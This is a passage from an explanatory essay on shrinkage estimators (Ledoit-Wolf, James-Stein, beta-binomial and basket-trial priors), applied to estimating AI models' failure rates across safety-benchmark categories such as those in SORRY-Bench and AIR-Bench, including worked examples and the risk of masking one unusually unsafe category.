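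The returns of that portfolio had a standard deviation of 9.55% a year, compared with 12.00% using the target alone and 12.37% using the sample matrix alone, with a workaround for its missing inverse. The weighted average also did better than a model with industry factors (10.84%) and one with five statistical factors (10.31%). Equal weighting, which had been hard to beat with methods based on expected returns, had the highest standard deviation at 17.75%, but it makes no attempt to reduce risk, which was all this test measured. The estimated weight on the target stayed at around 80% throughout, which Ledoit and Wolf interpret as four times as much error in the sample matrix as bias in the target.

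### Pulling eigenvalues toward their mean

Both of these targets rely on knowledge about stocks. In *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, Ledoit and Wolf (2004) offer a target for when the analyst has no prior knowledge of the data. It sets every variance to the average sample variance and every covariance to zero, which makes it a multiple of the identity matrix (a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). Researchers have since used the paper's estimator in cancer research and in a video game controlled with skateboard tricks, among other applications.

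The effect is easiest to see in the matrix's eigenvalues. Any *N* variables can be combined into *N* weighted sums that are uncorrelated with one another. The weights in each sum form an eigenvector, and the sum's variance is the corresponding eigenvalue. For stocks, the sum with the largest eigenvalue closely follows the whole market.

The first mix in a sample is the one that happened to vary most, and the last is the one that happened to vary least, so the largest eigenvalues tend to be too high and the smallest too low. The highest and lowest failure rates in a table tend to be too extreme for the same reason. If all the true eigenvalues were 1 and a large dataset had half as many variables as observations, the sample eigenvalues would run from about 0.09 to 2.9. An optimizer minimizing risk would favor the mixes with eigenvalues near 0.09, even though their true variance is 1.

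Shrinking toward the identity leaves the eigenvectors alone and moves every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way to their mean. The best fraction is

*b*² / (*a*² + *b*²),

where *b*² is the expected squared error of the sample matrix and *a*² is the squared distance of the true matrix from the target. The same fraction measures the benefit: a best weight of 0.6 removes 60% of the expected squared error. If the best weight is small, shrinkage isn't worth much.

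The shrunken eigenvalues are closer together than the true ones, as shrunken means are. Ledoit and Wolf attribute this to errors in the eigenvectors. A mix of the variables that only approximates the most variable mix has less variance, so its estimated variance should be less extreme too. In their simulations, the estimator was more accurate than the sample matrix in every scenario, and the theory, which assumes large datasets, was already a good approximation with 20 variables and 20 observations.

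### A separate correction for each eigenvalue

Using one weight for all eigenvalues works well if the true eigenvalues are close together or the data are scarce. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, point out that it hardly improves on the sample matrix when the true eigenvalues are spread out and the data are plentiful. They propose nonlinear shrinkage, which keeps the sample eigenvectors but corrects each eigenvalue by its own amount.

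The ideal replacement for a sample eigenvalue is the true variance of its mix of variables, which nobody can observe. Ledoit and Wolf estimated it using random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers. When there are many variables and observations, the ideal corrections depend only on the ratio between the two and on the distribution of the sample eigenvalues, and the analyst can estimate both.

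The 2020 review illustrates the difference between linear and nonlinear shrinkage with 4,000 variables and 18,000 observations. Of the true eigenvalues, 2,500 equal 0.8 and 1,500 equal 2, so their mean is 1.25. Linear shrinkage pulls every sample eigenvalue toward 1.25, although no true eigenvalue is near it. Nonlinear shrinkage moves the sample eigenvalues near the mean away from it. It lowers those between 1 and 1.25, which mostly belong to the group at 0.8, and raises those between 1.25 and 1.75, which mostly belong to the group at 2.

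Nonlinear shrinkage needs more data because it corrects each eigenvalue separately. As a rule of thumb, Ledoit and Wolf recommend it when there are more than 50 variables and more than 50 observations. With less data, linear shrinkage may be more accurate. In their own comparisons on stock returns, the nonlinear version did better. They have since developed another version, quadratic-inverse shrinkage. Yadav and colleagues explain that it works on the inverses of the eigenvalues, and *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the state of the art for financial data.

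### What the method assumes and leaves out

All these estimators treat returns as independent and identically distributed over time, meaning each month is a fresh draw from one unchanging distribution. Dividing π by *T* in the formula for the weight is correct only if the months are independent, and averaging old months with recent ones makes sense only if the true covariances have stayed the same. Ledoit and Wolf acknowledge that real returns violate the assumption but call it "an acceptable first-cut approximation." They doubted at the time that a more complicated model would predict better.

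Ledoit and Wolf's later work gives a reason to take change over time more seriously. With the economist Robert Engle, they built a model in which correlations move from day to day around long-run values, and they used nonlinear shrinkage to estimate those values. According to the 2020 review, models that allowed for change did better in a later comparison on daily stock returns than models that assumed a fixed matrix.

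*End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization* also warns that a matrix estimated from past returns may describe current conditions poorly. It adds that the theory behind nonlinear shrinkage requires extreme returns to be rare enough for the average twelfth power of a return to be finite, but measurements of stock returns suggest that averages stop being finite at around the fourth power. Even linear shrinkage needs a finite average fourth power to estimate π, which stock returns may not have.

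The target also has to suit the data. In a note to the working paper, Ledoit and Wolf say that the constant-correlation target would not be appropriate for a mix of asset classes such as stocks and bonds. Suppose ten stocks have correlations of 0.4 with each other, ten bonds have correlations of 0.6 with each other, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The average over all 190 pairs is 0.24, which is wrong for every pair. With such a poor target, the formula would give a larger γ and a smaller weight, which limits the harm but also the benefit. For this case the review suggests a target with five numbers: a variance for each group, a covariance within each group and a covariance between the groups.

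The method does not estimate expected returns, a task the working paper leaves to the manager. The journal article argues that estimating them is partly a matter for economists and for managers with private information, whereas only statistics can provide the covariances.

Ledoit and Wolf set aside the problem of estimating expected returns. A failure rate is a mean, like an expected return, so their portfolio results are not evidence that shrinking failure rates works. (A covariance matrix of safety categories would have a separate use, describing which categories tend to fail together.) But the derivation of the shrinkage weight is not specific to covariances, and requires only a set of noisy estimates, a target, and a way to measure the noise in each estimate and the noise it shares with the target.

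## The same formula applied to failure rates

Shrinking a table of failure rates is closer to James and Stein's method than to Ledoit and Wolf's, but Ledoit and Wolf's formula for the weight also works here.

Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, had already applied this kind of recipe to counts. They needed to estimate how often each of many possible outcomes occurs when most of them appear rarely or never in the data, as a step in mapping which genes in a bacterium are linked. In simulations with 1,000 possible outcomes and samples of 10 to 10,000, their shrunken frequencies had small errors in all four scenarios they tried. Simpler rules that add a fixed 1/2 or 1 to every count did very well in two scenarios and failed completely in another. The advantage came from letting the data set the amount of shrinkage. (Their frequencies must add up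 to one, which failure rates in separate categories need not do, so the simulations are only indirect evidence for safety tests.)

### Translating the terms

Ledoit and Wolf's weight on the target is (π − ρ) / (γ*T*), where *T* is the number of months. For failure rates, the number of tests per category, *n*, replaces *T*. The table assumes *K* categories with the same sampling variance, σ².

| Term | Covariance matrix | Failure rates |
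|---|---|---|
| *S* | Sample covariance matrix | Raw rates |
| *F* | Matrix with one shared correlation | Mean of the raw rates, used for every category |
| π/*T* | Sampling variances of the entries, summed | Sampling variances of the raw rates, summed: *K*σ² |
| ρ/*T* | Covariances between the entries and the target, summed | Covariances between the raw rates and their mean, summed: σ² |
| γ | Squared distance between target and sample matrix | Squared spread of the raw rates around their mean: *V* |

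The entry for ρ is σ² because each category supplies 1/*K* of the mean. A category's covariance with the mean is therefore σ²/*K*, and there are *K* categories to add up. The weight becomes

*w* = (*K*σ² − σ²) / *V* = (*K* − 1)σ² / *V*.

This is the James-Stein weight with *K* − 1 in place of *K* − 3. It is also the empirical Bayes weight, σ² / (σ² + τ²), with the total variance in the denominator estimated as *V*/(*K* − 1). Ledoit and Wolf derived their formula for large amounts of data and left out James and Stein's correction for chance variation in the spread. The correction hardly matters with 44 categories, where the constants are 43 and 41, but it matters more with 12, where they are 11 and 9.

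### Twelve categories with twenty tests each

Suppose a model takes 20 tests in each of 12 categories and fails 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 of them. That makes 24 failures in 240 tests, a mean of 10%. The squared distances of the raw rates from the mean add up to 0.065. At a failure rate of 10%, the sampling variance of a category's rate is 0.1 × 0.9 / 20 = 0.0045, which gives a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

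The sampling variances sum to 12 × 0.0045 = 0.054, and the noise shared with the mean is 0.0045. The Ledoit-Wolf weight is therefore (0.054 − 0.0045) / 0.065 = 0.76. The James-Stein weight is 9 × 0.0045 / 0.065 = 0.62.

| Failures in 20 tests | Categories | Raw rate | Ledoit-Wolf weight (0.76) | James-Stein weight (0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 3 | 5% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
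| 2 | 3 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 15% | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 12.4% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 25% | 13.6% | 15.7% |

The two weights are about equally accurate on average. The total variance of the raw rates is 0.065/11, or 0.0059. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a between-category variance of 0.0014, or a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If that is the true figure and the noise is roughly normal, the James-Stein weight should reduce the expected squared error by 57% and the Ledoit-Wolf weight by 54%. Because the difference is small, a safety tester has good reason to use the smaller weight, which keeps the estimate for the worst category closer to its raw rate.

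The data are also compatible with no true differences between the categories. Dividing the squared spread by the sampling variance gives 0.065 / 0.0045 = 14.4. If every category had the same failure rate, this ratio would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 11 and exceeds 14.4 about one time in five.

But this is weak evidence that the categories are alike. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, so that 5% and 15% were both ordinary values, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the differences only about a third of the time.

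### What changes when the data are counts

James and Stein assumed equal noise in every estimate, but the noise in a raw failure rate depends on the true rate. With 20 tests, the standard error is 3 percentage points when the true rate is 2% and 11 points when it is 40%.

Because of this, Stein's guarantee does not carry over. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (Nguyen, Pal and Dang, 2026) cites a 1971 result by Johnson that no shrinkage rule beats the raw rates for every possible set of true rates. For example, if a model always fails in one category and never fails in the other eleven, the raw rates are exactly right every time, and any shrinkage makes them worse. The harm is small here because the rates are so spread out that the James-Stein weight is only 0.04, which moves the 100% category to about 97%. But without the guarantee, the case for shrinking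 failure rates depends on the empirical Bayes argument.

The noise is also difficult to estimate. If it is estimated separately for each category, as Ledoit and Wolf do for each entry of the matrix, a raw rate *y* has an estimated sampling variance of *y*(1 − *y*)/*n*, which is zero for a category with no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports the same problem on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, where the standard formula gave some models error bars of zero width. But a model with a true failure rate of 10% in a category will pass all 20 tests about 12% of the time.

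The fault has little effect if the analyst uses one weight for all categories. The formula adds up the estimated variances, so the categories with failures offset most of the shortfall from those without. In the example, the weight falls only from 0.76 to 0.72. Hausser and Strimmer divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which makes the estimated variances right on average and brings the weight back to 0.75.

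The formula goes wrong when each category gets its own weight on the mean, which is the natural choice if some rates are noisier than others. The two categories with no failures appear to be perfectly measured, so their weight on the mean is zero and they stay at 0%. The category with five failures appears to be the noisiest, so its weight is 0.87.

Analysts also commonly give precise estimates more weight when they calculate the mean. Here, each category with no failures would get more than seven times the weight of the worst category, and the mean would drop from 10% to 5.5%. The worst category's raw rate of 25% would then shrink to 8%, which is below the failure rate of the test as a whole. This is the wrong way round for a safety test, because the categories with no failures keep their perfect scores while most of the evidence of a problem in the worst category is removed.

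### Pooled variances and the arcsine scale

The simplest fix is to calculate one sampling variance from the overall failure rate and use it for every category, as in the worked example. This understates the noise in categories with high true rates and overstates it where true rates are low, but every category gets a nonzero variance as long as the model fails at least one test. If it fails none, the pooled variance is also zero, and the results can't be used to estimate how the categories differ.

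Another repair is to convert the rates to a scale on which the noise hardly depends on the true rate, as Efron and Morris did for their baseball players. Brown (2008), in *In-season prediction of batting averages*, improved the conversion for small samples. For *x* failures in *n* tests, Brown's version is

arcsin √((*x* + 1/4) / (*n* + 1/2)),

which has a sampling variance of about 1/(4*n*). The added 1/4 removes most of the bias in the older version. The analyst shrinks the converted values and then squares their sines to turn them back into rates. For the 12 categories, the James-Stein weight on this scale is 0.60. The estimates run from 5.4% for the categories with no failures to 15.3% for the one with five.

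Brown found that the variance formula works reasonably well with more than about 12 tests and a true rate above about 15%. Most batters meet those conditions, but many safety categories don't. With ten tests and a true failure rate of 5%, the actual variance is a little over half the formula's value of 1/(4*n*), so using the formula would overstate the noise and shrink the estimates too much.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend estimating a single category's failure rate with a Bayesian calculation whose prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass, so a category with no failures in 20 tests gets an estimate of 1/22, or 4.5%. The calculation also shrinks the estimates, but toward 50%, and it would raise the average of the 12 categories from 10% to 13.6%. A prior centered on the other categories' failure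 rates would be better.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model provides such a prior and works with the counts directly. It assumes that the true failure rates come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Its density at a rate *p* is proportional to

*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1),

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that set its center and width. The probability of *x* failures in *n* tests is proportional to *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*). By Bayes' rule, the distribution of *p* after the tests is proportional to the product of the two:

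*p*^(*a* + *x* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* + *n* − *x* − 1).

This is another beta distribution, with *a* + *x* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* − *x* in place of *b*. The mean of a beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, so the estimate for the category is

(*x* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*).

The prior acts like *a* + *b* earlier tests with *a* failures. Write κ for *a* + *b* and *m* for the prior mean, *a*/κ. The estimate is then a weighted average of *m* and the raw rate, with a weight on *m* of

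*w* = κ / (κ + *n*).

A category with no failures needs no special treatment. Its estimate is κ*m* / (κ + *n*), which is above zero whenever *m* is.

The analyst still has to find *m* and κ. The variance of the prior is *m*(1 − *m*) / (κ + 1), so a larger κ means that the categories are more alike. One method is to match the observed mean and spread. If the between-category variance is τ², the variance of the raw rates should be

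*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)τ².

In the example, setting this equal to 0.0059 gives a τ² of 0.0015 and a κ of about 60. The prior has the same effect as 60 imaginary tests with six failures. With 20 real tests, the weight on the mean is 60/80, or 0.75, which is almost the same as the weight in the Ledoit-Wolf recipe.

Matching doesn't work if the raw rates vary no more than chance would produce, because κ is then infinite, or if there are no failures at all, because *a* is then zero. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which fits beta distributions to scores between 0 and 1, handles the second case by setting a tiny minimum value for *a* and *b*. In a safety test, that minimum would only give an estimate very close to zero, so it is better to take the prior from earlier models or related tests.

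The other common method is maximum likelihood, which picks the *m* and κ that make the observed counts most probable. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses it to fit mixtures of beta distributions to AI test results. A mixture could describe a model that is safe in most categories and very unsafe in a few. A single beta distribution fitted this way to the 12 categories has a κ of about 80 and a weight of 0.80.

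Chen and Lei (2025), in *Compound Estimation for Binomials*, use no prior. They estimate the average squared error at each possible weight from the counts, and choose the weight with the smallest estimate. For the 12 categories, this gives 0.82. The weight is higher than in the Ledoit-Wolf recipe mainly because their calculation treats the overall mean as fixed, which is reasonable with hundreds of categories but less so with 12.

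| Method | Weight on the mean | Estimate for 0 failures | Estimate for 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| James-Stein, arcsine scale | 0.60 | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| James-Stein | 0.62 | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Beta-binomial, matched to the spread | 0.75 | 7.5% | 13.8% |
| Ledoit-Wolf recipe | 0.76 | 7.6% | 13.6% |
| Beta-binomial, maximum likelihood | 0.80 | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| Chen and Lei | 0.82 | 8.2% | 12.7% |

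All six methods attribute most of the apparent difference between the categories to noise. Their estimates for the worst category differ by about three points. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) says that recent work on shrinkage in AI evaluation has raised practical questions about which model to choose and how much to smooth.

Some researchers choose κ themselves, but a value that works for one set of results can be badly wrong for another. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use at most 31 results to predict how often an AI system will succeed on a benchmark. They set κ to 2, so after 31 results the prior has only 6% of the weight. On 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, the average squared error of their predictions was 0.200 with a κ of 2, 0.208 with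 0.5 and 0.229 with 32. A κ of 2 suits rates that vary widely, since it implies a standard deviation of 29 points around a mean of 50%. In the example of the 12 categories, it would give the mean a weight of only 0.09 and remove very little of the noise.

In *DIAG*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested the beta-binomial formula inside a training method. Their system chooses which mathematics topics a model practices, based on how often questions on each topic have produced useful training examples. When they replaced the shrunken rates with raw ones, the trained model's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 52.8 to 51.8. This is modest support for shrinkage, since raw rates did better on two of the benchmarks and about half of the total difference came from a single benchmark.

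### Categories with different numbers of tests

The weight κ / (κ + *n*) falls as the number of tests *n* grows. The table applies the example's prior, with a mean of 10% and a κ of 60, to categories in which the model failed 20% of the tests.

| Tests in the category | Weight on the mean | Estimate for a raw rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 11.4% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| 50 | 0.55 | 14.5% |
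| 100 | 0.38 | 16.3% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 18.9% |

A category with three failures in ten tests would get an estimate of 12.9%, lower than the estimate for a category with 20 failures in 100, even though its raw failure rate is higher (30% versus 20%). *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a beta-binomial model for the same purpose, to make the result for a task with few questions less noisy.

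The pooled-variance method gives nearly the same weights. Each category's sampling variance is *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*. Dividing it by the total variance again gives a weight of the form κ / (κ + *n*), but with κ equal to *m*(1 − *m*)/τ². In the example, κ is 64 instead of 60.

Brown tested methods of this type on the 2005 baseball season, predicting each player's second-half batting average from his first-half average. The 567 players had very different numbers of attempts, from 11 upward. Raw averages predicted worse than giving every player the overall mean, while the best shrinkage method had about 40% less squared error than the overall mean. A variant of Efron and Morris's shrinkage method did much worse than the best one, which Brown relates to the variant's assumption of independence.

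Formulas with a separate weight for each category usually assume that the number of tests is unrelated to the failure rate. This kind of assumption fails in baseball, where better hitters tend to get more attempts. It would also fail in a safety test if testers wrote extra prompts for categories in which the model had already done badly. The common mean would then be too high for the categories with few tests, whose estimates depend on it most.

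With separate weights, the estimates also may not average to the overall failure rate. Chen and Lei note that this mismatch could cause problems if a court or regulator sees both figures. Their method avoids it by using the same weight for every category and calculating the mean from all tests together. But it shrinks a category with 500 tests as strongly as one with ten, which wastes much of the information in the larger category.

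### How little a few categories reveal about their spread

Every version of the weight depends on how much the true rates differ, which can be estimated only roughly from a few categories and not at all from one. Nguyen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood gives no usable beta prior when there is only one category. The likelihood keeps rising as the prior fits the observed rate more closely, so the estimate returns to the raw rate.

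Having twelve categories helps only a little. The chi-square distribution again gives a wide 95% interval for the between-category standard deviation, from zero to about 11 points. The weight on the mean could therefore be anything from 0.26 to 1, which would put the estimate for the worst category anywhere from 21% down to 10%. The likelihood is similarly uninformative, because the observed counts are only about 1.1 times as probable under the best-fitting beta distribution as they are if all the categories have the same rate.

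Adding categories helps more than using a more elaborate formula would. With 44 categories and the same variance in raw rates as in the example, the interval for the standard deviation would run from zero to 7 points. With 314 categories, as in AIR-Bench, it would run from 2.4 to 5 points, and the weight would lie between 0.65 and 0.89.

Tironi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They used five attempts at each problem to estimate two measures of a model's success over 60 attempts. Using the fitted distribution instead of the raw rates reduced the average error from 12.9 to 4.8 points on a collection with 30 problems per model, and from 13.7 to 1.4 points on one with 3,600. They note that the collections also differed in their models and problem difficulty, so the number of problems may not explain the whole gap. In the larger collection, their selection rule always chose a single beta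 distribution over a mixture.

With few categories, the estimated between-category variance is also often exactly zero. Suppose the true standard deviation in the example is 3.8 points. In about a third of test runs, the raw rates would be no more spread out than the average expected from chance alone. Subtracting the sampling variance would then leave zero or a negative number, which Brown's method sets to zero. The Ledoit-Wolf weight would be 1, and every category would get the same estimate even though the true rates differ.

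One remedy is to give the between-category standard deviation a prior, so that the estimate reflects a range of plausible values. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies on AI grading of short answers, refitted its model this way to avoid overconfidence from estimates stuck at the boundary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of when evaluators can end an AI evaluation early, did the same to compare nine test conditions. Six conditions met its standard for having no meaningful effect and three were undecided when analyzed separately, but all nine met the standard after pooling.

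The prior in that study favored differences of a few percentage points between conditions. Nine conditions provide little evidence against such a prior. An analyst who uses this remedy for safety categories should therefore check whether the worst category's estimate changes much under a prior that allows larger differences.

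## Whether safety categories are alike enough to share a mean

Each of these methods uses results from some categories to estimate the failure rate in another. A model's answers to requests about fraud, for example, affect its estimated failure rate on self-harm. Whether this makes sense depends on what the analyst knows about the categories before seeing any results.

### What exchangeability means

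Shrinking failure rates toward a shared mean assumes that the rates are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the category names would not change what the analyst expects. Before the test, the analyst must consider a rate of 30% for fraud and 5% for self-harm just as likely as the reverse.

Medical researchers make the same judgment in basket trials, which test one drug on small groups of patients who have different cancers but share a genetic mutation. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* (Zhou and Ji, 2024) says it is reasonable to assume the groups are alike enough to share a mean if nothing known before the trial suggests the drug is more likely to work in some groups than in others.

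Exchangeable failure rates can range from 1% to 90%, as long as the analyst can't tell in advance which categories will have the high rates.

Exchangeability is also different from independence. If the rates were independent, the result for fraud would carry no information about self-harm, and there would be no reason to shrink. In practice, a high rate for fraud suggests that the model refuses less in general, so one should expect a higher rate for self-harm too. The usual models describe the rates as independent draws from one distribution, but this independence holds only if the distribution is known, and Zhou and Ji point out that the rates are positively correlated when it is not.

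Stationarity, the assumption that all observations come from one unchanging distribution, is about comparisons over time. An update could double a model's failure rate in every category without making the categories less exchangeable, and a model that never changes can still have categories that are known to differ.

The categories' tests need to be comparable, as well as their true failure rates. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) distinguishes exchangeability of the true values from exchangeability of the experiments that measure them. SORRY-Bench uses ten instructions and the same judge in every category, but AIR-Bench 2024 gives its judge separate instructions for each category. Some AIR-Bench prompts on automated decision-making include a made-up résumé and test whether the model's answer gives an adequate warning. A low score in that category may partly reflect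 a different standard from those used in other categories.

Stein's theorem doesn't require exchangeable means, because it treats them as fixed numbers. The same paper cites a 1951 result by Herbert Robbins that, if the experiments are comparable, minimizing the average error over a fixed list of true values is equivalent to minimizing the expected error for one value drawn at random from the list. But someone worried about weapons has not picked a category at random, and should use whatever is already known about weapons.

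### Categories that differ by design

The main objection to a shared mean is that developers forbid some requests and allow others, so an analyst knows a lot about the categories in advance. The SORRY-Bench results from 2024 support this. Across 56 models, Xie and colleagues found average fulfillment rates of only 9% to 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, whereas most models usually gave legal advice. The average was below 50% in 36 of the 44 categories, which leaves eight at 50% or more. Each average covers 560 answers, so chance variation in the answers can't explain gaps of 40 points. (The same ten instructions lie behind each average, so an unusual set could still have shifted it.)

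Some of these differences follow published policies. In May 2024, the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, permitted discussion of adult topics but not erotica. GPT-4o fulfilled most requests for advice on adult topics and refused all ten requests for sexually explicit content. Developers also disagree. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request in all five advice categories. Policies also change over time. OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and AIR-Bench 2024 found that the two newest versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of requests in that category.

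The pattern persisted in 2026. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 harmful prompts, about two thirds of them from SORRY-Bench. The models refused 95% of requests about violent crimes and 92% about sex-related crimes, but only 47% of requests for specialized advice. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a successor to AIR-Bench 2024, scores answers from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. Many of the 14 models it tested scored below 0.10 on automated decision-making and on advice in regulated industries, while nearly all scored above 0.75 on non-consensual nudity.

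Two models in that test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 in every category only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Those scores therefore don't show how the models' own behavior would vary from category to category.

Exchangeability therefore does not hold for the full list of categories in these tests. Anyone who had read the 2024 results could have predicted that advice would be among the least refused categories in 2026. The remaining question is how much shrinking the categories toward a common mean anyway would harm the estimates.

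### Widely spread rates and a single odd category

The damage depends on how the categories differ. The table uses results from *You Shouldn't Have Asked* for two OpenAI models in six of the 14 categories. The raw rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, wholly or partly. The shrunken estimates come from applying the pooled-variance method to all 14 categories, with a separate weight for each based on its number of prompts.

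| Category | Prompts | GPT-4o, raw | GPT-4o, shrunken | GPT-5.3, raw | GPT-5.3, shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized advice | 10 | 80% | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Defamation | 12 | 58% | 47% | 17% | 14% |
| Elections | 10 | 50% | 40% | 0% | 8% |
| Sexual content | 25 | 24% | 24% | 16% | 14% |
| Privacy | 10 | 0% | 7% | 20% | 15% |
| Violent crimes | 13 | 0% | 6% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-4o's true failure rates vary widely across categories, with an estimated standard deviation of 18 points after subtracting the sampling variance. The mean therefore gets a weight of only 0.34 in a category with ten prompts, and shrinkage has relatively little effect. It should remove about a third of the expected squared error in such a category, and it doesn't change the order of the worst three categories.

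GPT-5.3 differs in that 13 of its 14 raw rates lie between 0% and 20% and vary no more than would be expected by chance. The other rate, for specialized advice, is 50%. One unusual category adds only a little to the estimated spread, which is 7.5 points. The common mean therefore gets a weight of 0.66 for a category with ten prompts, and the estimate for specialized advice falls by half.

A rate based on ten prompts could be misleading, but the other 15 models fulfilled 53% of the same requests on average, so GPT-5.3's true rate is probably much closer to 50% than to 25%. Shrinkage probably improves most of the estimates in this table but badly distorts this one, which readers would most want to know about.

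So a table in which nearly all categories look alike is riskier than one with obvious differences. It may also become the more common kind as models improve. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.70 or higher in 40 of 43 broad categories, but only 0.50 on erotic content, 0.42 on advice in regulated industries and 0.21 on automated decision-making. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.1 fell behind an earlier model mostly because of one area, illegal substances.

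### Priors that allow for clusters and outliers

If some categories have much higher rates than others but nobody can say in advance which ones, the rates are still exchangeable. But a normal or single-peaked beta prior may then have the wrong shape, because it implies that most rates are close to the mean.

A mixture prior assumes that each category belongs to one of several hidden groups, each with its own mean. Zhou and Ji explain that this preserves exchangeability because, before the test, every category has the same chance of belonging to any given group. The data then indicate which group each category probably belongs to, and its estimate borrows mainly from the other categories in that group.

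Suppose 80% of categories have a true failure rate of 5% and the other 20% have a rate of 60%. The mean is 16%, a rate that no category has. The table compares estimates shrunk toward that mean by the best amount with estimates from a prior that contains the two groups.

| Failures in ten tests | Raw rate | Shrunk toward the mean | Two-group prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 5% |
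| 2 | 20% | 19% | 7% |
| 3 | 30% | 28% | 33% |
| 4 | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| 5 | 50% | 45% | 60% |

Shrinking toward the mean removes only 15% of the expected squared error. The two-group prior removes 74%, partly by moving estimates away from the mean, as Ledoit and Wolf's nonlinear method does with eigenvalues.

This is a best case, because the example assumes that the analyst knows the two rates and the size of each group. The estimates are also very sensitive to one or two results, jumping from 7% to 58% when a category has four failures instead of two. A category with a true rate of 25% would usually get an estimate close to one of the two groups' rates, and either would be wrong. Estimating several groups from a dozen categories is harder than estimating one spread.

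If most categories are alike and only a few are extreme, a heavy-tailed prior needs fewer assumptions. One example is the t-distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but gives extreme values a higher probability. A normal prior moves each estimate in proportion to its distance from the mean, so the most extreme estimates move the most. With a t-distribution, the pull eventually weakens as the distance grows, so extreme estimates still shrink, but much less.

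Another option is to allow for categories that are unrelated to the rest. The exchangeability-nonexchangeability model, designed for basket trials, gives each group of patients some probability of sharing a distribution with the others and some probability of having its own. Analysts often set both to 50%.

A simplified version works well on GPT-5.3's results. Suppose each category has a 50% chance of sharing the failure rate of the 13 ordinary categories, about 10%, and a 50% chance of being unrelated to them, in which case every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Specialized advice had five failures in ten, which is about 60 times as probable if the category is unrelated. Its estimated rate is therefore 49%, compared with 25% from ordinary shrinkage. For a category with two failures in ten, both methods give about 15%.

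However, such a prior also does little to shrink failure rates that are high only by chance. In the earlier example of 44 categories that all had a true rate of 10%, there was a 43% chance that at least one would show four or more failures in ten tests. This prior would estimate the rate of a category with four failures at about 38%. In a safety test, that mistake is usually less serious than shrinking a rate that is truly high, since testers can check one suspicious category by writing more prompts for it.

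Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) tested several of these models in simulations in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*. Their main concern was that a treatment that does not work for one cancer would look effective there because it works for others. They argue that a fixed 50% probability does not respond strongly enough to the data, so an unusual group still borrows too much. The equivalent problem in a safety test is a dangerous category that looks safe because the others are safe.

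Their own version first sets aside any group whose response rate differs from every other group's by more than a chosen cutoff. It then lowers the probability of sharing for the remaining groups that look different. In simulations with one unusual group, this was the only method they discussed that could keep false positives at the intended rate while detecting more of the treatments that worked.

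The cutoff would need care in a safety test. Because a group must differ from every other group, two dangerous categories with similar failure rates would both pass the first step. The calibrated hierarchical model, a stricter method in the same comparison, stops nearly all borrowing if even one group looks different. This protects the unusual category, but the others lose the benefit of shrinkage.

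### Using what is already known

Defenders of shrinkage can reply that the model should include known differences between groups. Zhou and Ji describe two ways to do this. The analyst can use earlier evidence to sort the groups into sets and shrink only within each set, so that only groups in the same set need to be exchangeable. Or the analyst can use a regression to predict each rate from known characteristics, so that only the departures from the predictions need to be exchangeable.

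Basket trials also offer a simple way to handle unequal starting points. Some cancers respond better than others to any treatment, so an analyst can shrink the improvement over the standard treatment instead of the response rate itself. For GPT-5.3, the equivalent would be to shrink the difference between its rate in each category and the average for other models. Specialized advice would then hardly stand out. (A later section compares targets of this kind.)

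A developer's policy also affects what should count as a failure. If the developer allows legal advice, a model that gives it has not failed, and the result does not belong in the same table as results for help with violent crime. Removing permitted requests should make the remaining categories more alike. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* partly does this by using only prompts that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labeled unsafe. That excluded 87 of the 440 SORRY-Bench instructions, but specialized advice still had by far the lowest refusal rate.

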